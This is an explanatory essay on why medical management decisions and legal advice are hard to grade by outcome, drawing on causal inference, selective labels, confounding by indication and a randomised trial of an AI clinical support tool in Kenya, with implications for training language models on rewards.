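# Why Clinical Judgment and Legal Advice Resist Outcome Verification

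## What it means to check professional advice by its outcome

Outcome verification means judging a decision or a piece of advice by what happened after someone followed it. For example, we might judge a doctor's recommendation to operate by how the patient did afterward, or a lawyer's recommendation to settle by how things turned out for the client. This is an excellent test for some kinds of work. A programmer can run a program and see whether it does what it should. Treatment decisions and legal advice can rarely be tested so clearly, for reasons that researchers on the quality of medical care were already describing in the 1960s.

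Those reasons have become more important in practice because of how developers now train language models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary text. Part of that training depends on automatically grading many thousands of the model's answers, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for advice about surgery.

### How a reward trains a model

During this kind of training a language model receives a question and writes an answer. Some procedure gives the answer a number, the reward signal, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that answers with high numbers become more likely. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, write the aim as maximising

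J(θ) = E[ r(x, a, y) ]

Here x is the question, a is a reference answer, y is the model's own answer, and r is the reward, between 0 and 1. θ is the model's parameters, and E is the average over the questions and the model's answers to them. In the simplest algorithm, each answer moves the parameters in the direction that makes that answer more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. The reward is the only measure of the answer's quality in the calculation, so a mistaken reward trains the model just as effectively as a correct one.

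A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by checking the answer against a test or a known solution. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. In coding, it checks whether the code passes a set of test cases. These checks take moments, cost almost nothing, and give the same result every time, regardless of anyone's opinion of the answer. Speed and low cost matter because training requires grading so many answers. Su and colleagues collected 160,000 judged answers, four for each of 40,000 questions, just to train their small grading model.

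Even in mathematics, many answers are hard to check with a simple rule. In an earlier version of *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined real examination problems and found that only 60.3% of the reference answers in mathematics were single numbers or expressions that a rule could easily match. Across a wide range of subjects, the share was 45.4%.

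The 2026 paper presents its method as an extension of verifiable rewards to medicine and law, and it does extend them to exam questions in those fields. The questions come from ExamQA, a set of 638,000 college-level exam questions, and basic medicine and law are the two most common subjects in the test set. A second language model compares each answer with the examiner's answer, and the reward is the probability it assigns to a match. After training, the model answered 31.2% of the questions correctly across all subjects, compared with 24.2% for a model trained with a simple matching rule and 15.0% before any training. But the reference answers exist because examiners choose questions that have them. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* is more pessimistic. It argues that training on verifiable rewards does not naturally extend to healthcare or law, and proposes removing the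 checker and training the model to make the reference answer itself more probable. This method also needs a reference answer, and no one has one for a patient deciding whether to have an operation.

### Clinical judgment and legal advice

Clinical judgment includes at least diagnosis and management. In diagnosis, a doctor names a pattern of symptoms, signs and test results. In management, the doctor and the patient decide what to do about it, including treatment, further tests and follow-up. *Management Reasoning (2019)*, a paper on how medical schools might teach management, states that a diagnosis is usually right or wrong, while a management problem typically has several reasonable solutions. A patient's preferences should not affect whether the doctor diagnoses cancer, but they nearly always affect what the two of them should do next. A doctor with enough information can settle a diagnosis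 at a single moment, whereas a management plan changes as the patient's condition does.

Even when several plans are reasonable, not every plan is. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Management reasoning scripts*, studied ten short videos of staged consultations. In one of the videos they considered least effective, the physician fluently explained why treatment was needed, recommended a single drug, listed its side effects and arranged a follow-up visit without letting the patient speak. The drug may have been a good choice, but they faulted how the physician arrived at it. Because the consultations were staged, there was no health outcome to check. The study was small, with ten videos and four reviewers, but it shows that people can criticise a management decision in some detail without knowing how it turned out.

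Legal advice divides in a similar way. Some of it states the law, such as how long an injured person has to sue or whether a spoken agreement to sell a house binds the seller. Another lawyer can check these statements against statutes and decided cases. The rest is advice on what to do, such as whether to sue, settle or wait, where the law usually permits more than one course and leaves the choice to the client. Even a statement of the law can be a forecast, because a court that rules on an open legal question partly creates the answer, whereas a biopsy looks for something already in the body.

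### A man with prostate cancer and a client with an offer

A man of 65 learns that he has localised prostate cancer, which has not spread beyond the prostate. His doctors place it in the favourable intermediate-risk group, one step above the lowest. Under the American Urological Association's guideline *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (2026), doctors should discuss three options with such a patient: surveillance, radiation and surgery to remove the prostate. Suppose he has ruled out radiation. He must now choose between immediate surgery and surveillance, which involves regular tests and later treatment if the cancer advances.

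He has better evidence than most patients. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy between 2001 and 2009. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported deaths and the spread of the disease after a median of 15 years. Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, in *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, reported what the men said about their daily lives.

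| Result | Monitoring | Surgery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer (median 15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% | Hamdy and colleagues |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body (median 15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% | Hamdy and colleagues |
| Wore pads for urinary leakage (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% | Donovan and colleagues |
| Erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% | Donovan and colleagues |
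| Got up at least twice a night to urinate (year 12) | 47% | 34% | Donovan and colleagues |

The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance. The difference in spread is larger, and so are the differences in side effects, which don't all favor the same option. Men who choose monitoring may still have treatment later, as 61% of the monitoring group had surgery or radiotherapy by the end of follow-up.

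His age complicates matters. Among men of 65 and over, 5.9% of the monitoring group died of prostate cancer, compared with 3.0% of the surgery group. Among younger men, the figures were 1.5% and 1.7%. Hamdy and colleagues rightly advise caution, because the older men's figures are based on only 18 deaths and two comparable trials found no such effect of age. It is also unclear how far the trial applies to him. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* points out that the ProtecT doctors diagnosed their patients without modern MRI scans and relied mainly on a blood test to monitor them, so the figures do not apply directly to men with confirmed low-risk disease under surveillance today.

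Even a man's prostate cancer diagnosis is less certain than it looks. Among the men in the trial who had surgery within a year, about a third had a higher-grade tumour than their biopsy had suggested. A man who chooses monitoring doesn't get this check on his biopsy, because his prostate isn't removed and examined.

The other case is invented and simpler to describe. A client hurt in a road accident is suing the other driver, whose insurer offers $80,000 to settle. If she accepts, she can't reopen the claim. If she refuses, the case continues towards a trial, with further costs, and a jury may award her more than $80,000, less, or nothing. The decision is hers, and she asks her lawyer what to do.

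### Five obstacles

Anyone who wanted to mark the advice in these two cases by its results would run into the following difficulties.

1. The outcome comes late. After a median of 15 years only 45 of the 1,643 men in ProtecT had died of prostate cancer, and Hamdy and colleagues consider follow-up to 20 years and beyond crucial. The client might wait a year or more for a verdict, and longer if either side appeals.
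2. Nobody observes the alternative. If the man has surgery and is well at 80, he can't find out how he would have fared under monitoring. Researchers call this missing half of the comparison the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same person under the option not taken. If the client accepts the offer, she never learns what the jury would have awarded. (If she refuses and goes to trial she is better placed, since she knows exactly what she turned down.)
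3. Experts go on disagreeing. Hamdy and colleagues still describe the management of localised prostate cancer as controversial, more than two decades after their own trial began. Two experienced lawyers could read the client's file and put quite different values on her claim without either having made a mistake that the other could point to.
4. People want different things. One man would put up with leakage to halve the risk that his cancer spreads, and another would not. A client with rent due may sensibly accept $80,000 that a richer client with the same claim would sensibly refuse.
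5. Opponents respond. The insurer chose its figure with an eye to what the client was likely to do, and may raise or withdraw the offer once she answers. A tumour can become resistant to a drug, but it makes no guesses about the patient's intentions, so this difficulty falls mainly on legal advice.

Delay and missing alternatives hide the result of advice, though patience and enough similar cases might reveal more of it. Differing aims would remain a problem even if the result were fully visible. If the person advised could see both of his possible futures in full, nobody could call the advice right or wrong until he said which he preferred.

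### Process and outcome

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied how to measure the quality of medical care. Donabedian (2005), in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, a reprint of his paper of 1966, separates the outcome of care from its process. Outcome means recovery, restored function or survival. Process means what the doctor did: whether she gathered the right information, whether it justified the diagnosis and the treatment, and whether she carried the treatment out competently. (He adds a third heading, structure, for things like equipment and staff qualifications.)

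Donabedian saw that outcomes tend to be concrete and that few people dispute the importance of survival. His objections to judging care by them overlap a good deal with the obstacles above. Relevant outcomes may take decades to appear, and many things besides medical care affect them. Doctors often don't know what success rate to expect, so a bad result may reflect the limits of medicine rather than a failure to apply it. Judging results also involves values. Fixing a dislocated hip in a set position counted as good practice for white patients, but it could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle. Poor results also don't show where the fault lay.

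Judging the process avoids the wait for outcomes, because a colleague can assess on the same day whether the doctor applied what the profession currently knows to be good care. Donabedian thought such judgments were less stable and less final than measured outcomes, though perhaps more relevant to evaluating a practitioner. They also depend on the records. In one study of Michigan hospitals, reviewers changed their assessment in 12.6% of cases after interviewing the attending physicians. A more serious problem is that the standards themselves could be wrong, so someone eventually has to check whether the approved process helps patients. For this reason, Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of the quality of care.

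The distinction also applies fairly well to the client's lawyer. Before any jury hears the case, one can check whether he investigated the accident, estimated the damages, passed on the offer promptly, explained the risk of getting nothing and asked the client what she needed the money for.

### What can be checked at once

Some things in medicine and law can be checked quickly and objectively. A pharmacist or a program can compare a prescribed dose with the permitted range for the patient's weight and kidney function. The radiotherapy patients in ProtecT were due 74 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) in 37 sessions, which is 2 gray a session, so a plan that delivered 3 would have been an error under the protocol. In most civil cases in the US federal courts, a party who wants to appeal has 30 days from the judgment to file a notice, so anyone with a calendar can tell whether the notice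 is late. A reader can also look up whether a case cited in a legal brief exists.

These checks are about as easy to run and repeat as those in mathematics, and they catch serious errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a missed deadline, that can do more damage than a debatable judgment about surgery or settlement. But they work better for rejecting advice than for approving it. A brief that relies on a non-existent case is defective whatever else it contains, but a real case may not support the point for which the lawyer cites it, and a correctly calculated dose may be of the wrong drug. Even if every date and citation were right in the lawyer's letter urging the client to refuse the $80,000, she would still not know whether to refuse it.

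## Theory: why a single outcome says little about a decision

If the client refused the $80,000 and then lost at trial, she would probably conclude that her lawyer had advised her badly. She might be right, but one verdict is weak evidence of bad advice. Usually nobody sees what would have happened under a different choice, and even when somebody does, a good decision can turn out badly through luck. Statisticians have a precise notation for the first of these problems, the unseen alternative.

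### Potential outcomes

Take the man with prostate cancer. Let Y(1) be his health at 80 if he has surgery now, and Y(0) his health at 80 if he chooses monitoring. Both are potential outcomes, and the effect of surgery on him is the difference between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

Jerzy Neyman used this idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to causal questions in general in the 1970s. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, or therefore the difference between them. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In an example from *Problem of causal inference*, a patient called Joyce lives another four years on the standard treatment but would have died after one year with a new operation. The standard treatment therefore gave her three extra years, but her doctors can observe only that she lived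 for four.

Holland also insists that an effect is always relative to some other option. This matters for the man's choice because most of the monitored men in the ProtecT trial eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. The trial therefore compared surgery now with treatment later if needed, and it can't show how either compares with never treating the cancer.

People can sometimes, for practical purposes, see both potential outcomes. Holland's example is a light switch. We leave it off and see a dark room, then turn it on and see a lit one, and conclude that the switch caused the light. This assumes that the room would respond the same way at either moment, and that leaving the switch off first doesn't change what happens when we turn it on. A computer program under test meets both assumptions. A programmer can run the old version on some input, restore the machine to its earlier state and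 run the new version on the same input, which is a large part of why code is so easy to check. Some treatments come fairly close, since a patient with hay fever can take one tablet this month and another the next. But a man who has had his prostate removed can't go back and try monitoring, and a client who has signed away her claim can't then take it to a jury.

Another way around the problem is to find two cases so alike that the result in one can stand in for the missing result in the other. Laboratory scientists prepare their samples carefully for this reason, and lawyers do something similar when they value a claim by looking up awards for similar injuries. Holland points out that careful preparation can make it plausible that two samples are alike enough, but can't prove it. The assumption is much more plausible for two samples of steel than for two injured people.

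### What randomisation recovers

Statisticians usually give up on the individual effect and estimate an average instead:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the average over everyone in the population. We still observe only one of the two values for each person. But if researchers assign people to the two options randomly, the assignment doesn't depend on how anyone would have fared under either. The average outcome among people assigned to surgery then estimates the average of Y(1), and the average among those assigned to monitoring estimates the average of Y(0). The difference between the two estimates the average effect, and becomes more accurate as the number of people grows.

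The average may still be a poor guide to any particular person. In ProtecT the cancer spread in 9.4% of the men assigned to monitoring and 4.7% of those assigned to surgery. Even if these percentages are exact, we would see them whether surgery prevented spread in 4.7 of every 100 men and caused it in none, or prevented it in 9.4 and caused it in 4.7 others. It is biologically far-fetched that surgery would cause so much spread, but the trial's totals don't rule it out.

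Either way, at least nine in ten of the men whose cancer did not spread after surgery would also have avoided spread under monitoring. So if our man has the operation and his cancer never spreads, we learn almost nothing about whether he needed the surgery.

If surgery had the same effect on everyone, the average would apply exactly to him. Holland suggests a partial check, splitting the population into groups and comparing the average effect in each. The ProtecT results for older and younger men allow such a comparison, but too few of the men died for it to show much. Even if the average effect were the same in every group, the effect could still differ between people within a group.

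### A correct refusal that loses

If the client refuses the offer and goes to trial, she does learn both potential outcomes, but the verdict still doesn't show whether refusing was the right decision.

To see why, suppose that winning would pay her $200,000, losing would pay nothing, and the trial would cost her $30,000 either way. If p is her chance of winning, refusing is worth on average

200,000p − 30,000

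dollars. This exceeds $80,000 when p is above 0.55. (The calculation assumes that she cares only about the average sum. A client who couldn't afford to lose $30,000 might reasonably want much better odds.) Suppose one lawyer puts her chance at 60%, which makes refusing worth $90,000, and another puts it at 40%, which makes it worth $50,000. They will give her opposite advice.

If the true chance of winning is 60%, refusing is correct, but 40% of clients who refuse will lose. If the chance is 40%, refusing is a mistake, but 40% of clients who refuse will win. Anyone who judged the advice to refuse by the verdict would therefore be wrong 40% of the time in either case.

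Decision analysts therefore distinguish a good decision from a good outcome. They call a decision good if it follows from the available options, the information at the time and what the person wants. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) acknowledges that people still naturally judge decisions by their results, as when a company judges a hiring decision by how well the new employee performs. Baron and Hershey (1988) found in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that this habit is hard to break, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) confirmed it with 692 participants.

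A verdict does carry some information, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose that before the trial we think the two lawyers equally likely to have the right figure, so the odds between them are 50:50. The client loses. A loss had a probability of 0.4 if the optimistic lawyer was right and 0.6 if the pessimistic one was. We multiply each side of the odds by the matching probability:

(50 × 0.4) : (50 × 0.6) = 40 : 60

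After the loss, there is still a 40% chance that the lawyer who told her to refuse had the right figure. A win would have moved the odds just as far in the other direction.

More verdicts would help, if the cases were comparable (the same true chance of winning in each) and independent (no verdict affecting another). Each win multiplies the odds in favour of the optimist by 1.5 and each loss divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of wins over losses counts. It takes a surplus of eight to reach odds of about 25 to 1. The usual calculation for planning an experiment gives a similar sense of scale. Suppose we want no more than a 5% risk of rejecting the 40% figure when it is true, and an 80% chance of rejecting it when the truth is 60%. The number of cases required is roughly

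n = 0.24 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 47

The 0.24 is p(1 − p), the variance of a single verdict, which is the same at 40% and 60%. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and the divisor is the square of the gap between the lawyers' estimates. A lawyer who tried five such cases a year would need more than nine years to collect 47 verdicts. The 20-point gap is a large disagreement, and halving it would roughly quadruple the number of cases needed.

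### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

All 47 verdicts would have to come from clients who refused their offers, because clients who accept never get a verdict. (The disputes that do reach trial are also an unusual selection.) The missing verdicts are an example of selective labels. In machine learning, a "label" is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, and here an earlier decision determines which cases have one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) coined the term and used bail as one example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never finds out whether he would have come back for trial.

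Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge, who also sees them in court, releases the 60 who seem steady, and 6 of them (10%) fail to return. If the judge had released the other 40 as well, 16 of them would have failed to return, but nobody observes this. The true rate for defendants with this file is 22%, while the records show 10%. A model trained on the records would give every such defendant a 10% risk and might recommend releasing the 40 whom the judge had good reason to hold. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes bail as a promising use of machine learning, because the prediction is concrete and judges make millions of these decisions each year, but still finds it complicated to compare an algorithm with the judges.

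*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of programs that look for heart attacks and related emergencies in electrical recordings of the heart, points out that medical researchers have studied a version of this problem since at least the 1980s under the name verification bias. Missing labels distort a model's testing as well as its training. For example, doctors might send 200 of 1,000 patients with chest pain for a definitive test and find a blocked artery in 100 of them. Another 40 patients, who had fainter signs and were not tested, also have one. A program that picks out 90 of the 100 known cases and 10 of the 40 unknown ones would appear to detect 90% of blocked arteries, when it actually detects 100 out of 140, or 71%.

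Missing outcomes affect some comparisons more than others. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers' decisions. Where the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. Where it would have granted a loan that an officer had refused, there was no loan, so he had no outcome to look up. He could therefore check whether the algorithm was right to be stricter than the officers, but not whether it was right to be more generous.

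*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method, contraction, that works within this limit. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a stricter one releases 80. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, removes the ten the algorithm rates as riskiest, and compares the failures among the remaining 80 with those among the stricter judge's 80. The method needs a lenient judge to start from, and the court has to assign cases more or less at random so that each judge sees a similar mix. If no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, the method can't show how such people would have behaved.

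Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chose between demanding cash and releasing the person without a deposit. In a random subset of hearings, the judge also saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula that uses age and criminal history.

A judge can make two kinds of error here: releasing someone who then misbehaves, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved. Only the first appears in the records. To see how randomising helps, suppose that out of 100 hearings with the advice, judges release 80 people and 10 of them misbehave. Out of 100 without it, they release 75 and 12 misbehave. Let N be the unknown number in each hundred who would behave if released. With the advice, judges release 70 of these people and wrongly demand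 cash from the other N − 70, so they make 10 + (N − 70) errors. Without it, they release 63 of them and make 12 + (N − 63) errors. Judges therefore make nine fewer errors with the advice, whatever N is. N cancels because randomising made the two groups alike, so we can measure how much the advice helped without knowing how often the judges were wrong.

In the real trial the advice did not noticeably help, as the judge's error rate was about the same with the recommendations as without. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the formula would have done on its own, which is harder to answer because no hearing was decided by the formula alone. In 89 of the 943 hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge demanded cash and the formula would have released the person. In those 89 cases, the formula could have made anywhere from 89 fewer errors than the judge, if everyone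 would have behaved, to 89 more, if no one would have. From this group of hearings alone, the difference between their error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range almost 19 percentage points wide. Combining both groups of hearings can narrow the range, and the formula still did worse than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime. It too often recommended cash for people who would have behaved.

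This design suits decisions that depend on one unknown, such as what a defendant would do if released, but a treatment decision depends on two. To tell whether a doctor was right to operate, we would need to know how the patient would have done both with the operation and without it.

### When sicker patients get the stronger treatment

Records can mislead even when they contain an outcome for every patient. The reasons a doctor chooses a treatment often affect the outcome too. If doctors give the stronger treatment to sicker patients, the treatment will look worse than it is. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication.

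Suppose 1,000 patients have the same infection, half of them severely. A strong treatment lowers every patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points compared with the standard one. Doctors sensibly give it to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| | Strong treatment | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 120 of 400 died (30%) | 40 of 100 died (40%) |
| Mild cases | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 60 of 400 died (15%) |
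| All patients | 125 of 500 died (25%) | 100 of 500 died (20%) |

Overall, more patients died on the better treatment. Holland gives a formula for the discrepancy, which holds when the effect is the same for everyone:

observed difference = true effect + (E[Y(0)] among the treated − E[Y(0)] among the untreated)

The term in brackets compares the two groups' mortality if everyone had received the standard treatment, when 35% of the patients who got the strong treatment would have died, compared with 20% of the others. So the observed difference in mortality is −10 + (35 − 20) = +5 points. A language model that was rewarded for low mortality in these records and had no information about severity would learn to advise against the treatment that saves lives.

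Comparing severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild recovers the true effect, but this requires a record of how ill each patient was. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* studies the problem in intensive care, where severity often guides the choice of treatment and can by itself create a non-causal link between treatment and outcome. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for new researchers studying drug effects, lists several partial remedies, such as comparing the drug with another active drug and measuring severity where possible. It also warns that routine records are often incomplete on severity, lifestyle and whether patients took their medicine.

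Donabedian considered it essential to check the process of care against its results, but such checks face the same difficulty. In *The role of 'confounding by indication' in assessing the effect of quality*, de Koning, Klazinga and colleagues (2005) examined whether following the guidelines on stroke prevention in general practice led to fewer strokes. An expert panel reviewed the care of 86 patients, some of whom had had strokes. The researchers encountered a variant of confounding by indication, which they suspect is common in research on the quality of care. The same problem can arise in diabetes, because doctors tend to treat sicker patients more aggressively and those patients may still do worse. *Do Treatment Quality Indicators Predict Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Diabetes?* therefore adjusts for age, the duration of the diabetes, earlier risk levels, current drugs and many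 other factors.

Lawyers' records can have the same flaw. A lawyer known for handling difficult cases will attract more of them, and may lose more often than a mediocre colleague who takes only easy ones.

### What delay adds

A result that arrives after 15 years reflects everything that happened in those years. The man may have a heart attack, change hospitals or take a drug that did not exist when he made his choice. He and his doctors also keep making decisions. If they test him twice a year, they will decide about 30 times whether to continue monitoring, and his health at 80 will depend on all of those decisions as well as the original one. It would be a mistake to credit or blame only the advice he got at 65.

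Medical practice also changes, and a man choosing today wants to know about monitoring as doctors do it now. He can't assume, as we do with the light switch, that the same option will have the same result at a different time. The lawyers' 47 verdicts have this problem on a smaller scale. Over nine years, a higher court might change the rules on damages, or juries might become more generous, and the early cases would not be comparable with the late ones.

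Developers also replace language models much faster than results like these arrive, so the model that advised the man will be long out of use by the time anyone knows how he fared. His result might still help train a successor if somebody kept a record of the advice, especially if the advice came down to a simple choice, such as surgery or monitoring. The result would be less useful if it depended on how the model explained the risks to him, because the newer model would have explained them differently.

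### Learning from many noisy outcomes

A developer could reply that training needs to improve a policy, meaning a rule for what to advise in each kind of case, and doesn't need to establish whether any one piece of advice was right. Training can improve a policy using results that each provide almost no information on their own.

Training maximises the average reward, E[r]. Suppose the recorded result is r + ε, where ε is luck that averages zero whatever the model advised. Then E[r + ε] = E[r], so training still pushes the model in the right direction on average. Luck makes each training step more erratic, but more data can correct for that. If thousands of clients with a true 60% chance of winning refused their settlement offers, they would end up with more on average than similar clients who accepted. A model trained on those amounts would learn to advise refusal, without anyone having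 to judge which clients had been well advised.

This is a good reply to the claim that noise alone makes outcomes useless, but it requires a great many comparable cases. With a 60% chance, refusing is worth only $10,000 more on average than accepting, while a single trial results in either a gain of $170,000 or a loss of $30,000. It would take about 750 trials to detect the advantage reliably, by the same calculation as before. The figure is far above 47 because the comparison is now between 60% and the break-even point of 55%. Clients also differ in ways that matter, and ten yes-or-no facts about a client divide cases into 1,024 kinds. A model can pool similar kinds and need far less data than that suggests, but then it depends on a judgment about which differences are unimportant.

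More data also doesn't correct errors that all run in the same direction. In the infection example, a cautious analyst with 500 patients on each treatment might attribute the misleading 5-point difference to chance. With 50,000 on each, she could practically rule out chance, but the difference would still be misleading. In principle, training a model could avoid this problem, because the model draws its answers partly at random. If patients always followed its suggestions, training would amount to a large randomised trial. But patients would have to consent to the experiment, and might still ignore the advice. More often, developers will have only records of choices that doctors, lawyers and clients made for their own reasons.

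Those records therefore have to include at least every reason for the decision that also affects the result, but often they don't. D'Amour mentions the "intangibles" that a human decision-maker may take into account and never write down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, and notes that a number of existing methods assume there are none. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that without that assumption, when decision-makers see more than the records contain, the data give a range instead of a single figure. To get a single figure, it has to assume that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had a real chance of being decided either way.

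That last assumption requires variation in what people chose. If doctors gave a certain kind of patient the strong treatment one time in a hundred, a standard correction counts each treated patient a hundred times, so the estimate depends on a few people. If they never gave it, the correction has no treated patients to count. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases that humans find easiest to rule out never appear in the data. So when every expert makes the same choice, which would normally be reassuring, the records can't show whether they were wrong.

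Finally, developers have to agree on what counts as success, because the reward used in training is a single number. A model rewarded for preventing spread would learn from ProtecT to recommend surgery, while one rewarded for preventing leakage would learn to recommend monitoring. To reward both, developers have to decide how much weight to give each. Surgery reduced spread by 4.7 percentage points and increased the use of pads by 9 to 13 percentage points. On these two results alone, a man should choose surgery if he thinks spread is three times as bad as wearing pads, but monitoring if he thinks they are equally bad. A larger trial would make the percentages more precise, but developers would still have to decide whose weights to use.

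## Randomised trials in clinics and legal aid

Developers could test a model's medical advice much as drug companies test a drug, by giving it to some clinicians at random and later comparing the average results. Most studies of medical language models have used written cases instead, which show whether a model's answer resembles a doctor's but not what happens to patients. One of the first large trials to measure patients' results took place in Kenya in 2025. It illustrates what a trial can establish and how many people it requires.

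### The AI Consult trial

Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who treat the full range of everyday illness after a three-year diploma, often with no senior colleague to consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool called AI Consult in 16 of these clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). While the officer types into the patient's electronic record, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then shows green if the model found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can accept, change or ignore the model's suggestions.

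The researchers randomised officers instead of patients, since an officer who used the tool for one patient would remember what she had learned from it when she saw the next. They gave the tool to 52 officers and withheld it from 51. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, most of them with fevers or infections. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

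The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem, such as an inappropriate prescription, a missed diagnosis, or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

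The odds of failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. For events this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a risk ratio, so 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool. But the interval runs from 45% fewer to 8% more, so the trial did not show that the tool helped. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult led to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

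This outcome depended on expert judgment. Two family physicians independently reviewed each reported event without knowing which arm the patient was in. They decided whether it met the definition of failure and whether it was related to the original complaint, and a third physician settled any disagreement they couldn't resolve by discussion. Someone who calls a prescription inappropriate is assessing the process of care, in Donabedian's terms, as much as its result. Blinding prevented the physicians from deliberately favouring either arm. But if they shared a mistaken view about, say, when a child needs antibiotics, they would have applied it to both arms, and no later result would have revealed the error.

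The 14-day limit may also miss some benefits of a second opinion. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer thought he had a cold, but AI Consult flagged his high heart rate. She then listened to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. In the control arm, a boy like this might have recovered from his cold within two weeks and counted as a success.

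### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Officers without the tool did slightly better on the raw percentages, but those with it did better on the adjusted odds ratio. NPR reported only the adjusted result, as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics, because the trial randomised officers and there were only six or seven per clinic. At the Kawangware clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 329 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 24. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were sicker or quicker to report trouble, the raw difference between the groups partly reflects differences between clinics.

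An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 failed (3%) | 16 of 400 failed (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 failed (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 failed (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 failed (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 failed (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic, yet the officers who use it have more failures overall, because they saw most of their patients at the clinic where failures are common. The arithmetic is the same as for the infection and its two treatments, but here the imbalance arose by chance rather than from doctors' choices. Randomisation removes such imbalances on average, but any single trial can still be unbalanced, and this is more likely when it randomises about 100 officers rather than 10,000 patients.

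The trial's statistical model gave each clinic and each officer a separate baseline risk, so it mainly compared patients at the same clinic. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. That fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another. When Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for the patients' characteristics, the time of the visit and the officers' experience, the odds ratio changed to 0.72, with an interval of 0.50 to 1.03.

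The adjusted result deserves more weight because the raw one does not account for a large and visible imbalance. But the whole trial had only 196 failures, and any evidence of benefit depends on the model used for the adjustment.

### Better notes and ignored alerts

The tool had a much clearer effect on what the officers wrote. The physician panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated how far they agreed that the diagnosis was appropriate, the treatment plan was appropriate and the notes were comprehensive. The adjusted odds ratios in favour of AI Consult were 1.74 for diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the notes, and all three intervals lay well above 1. These outcomes are common, so the odds ratios are not close to risk ratios. If half the control records reached a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 64% of the AI Consult records reached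 it.

The tool may have improved care in ways that the outcome measure was too crude to detect. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, makes a similar argument in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many primary care patients have illnesses that pass without treatment, so even much better reasoning may change few results.

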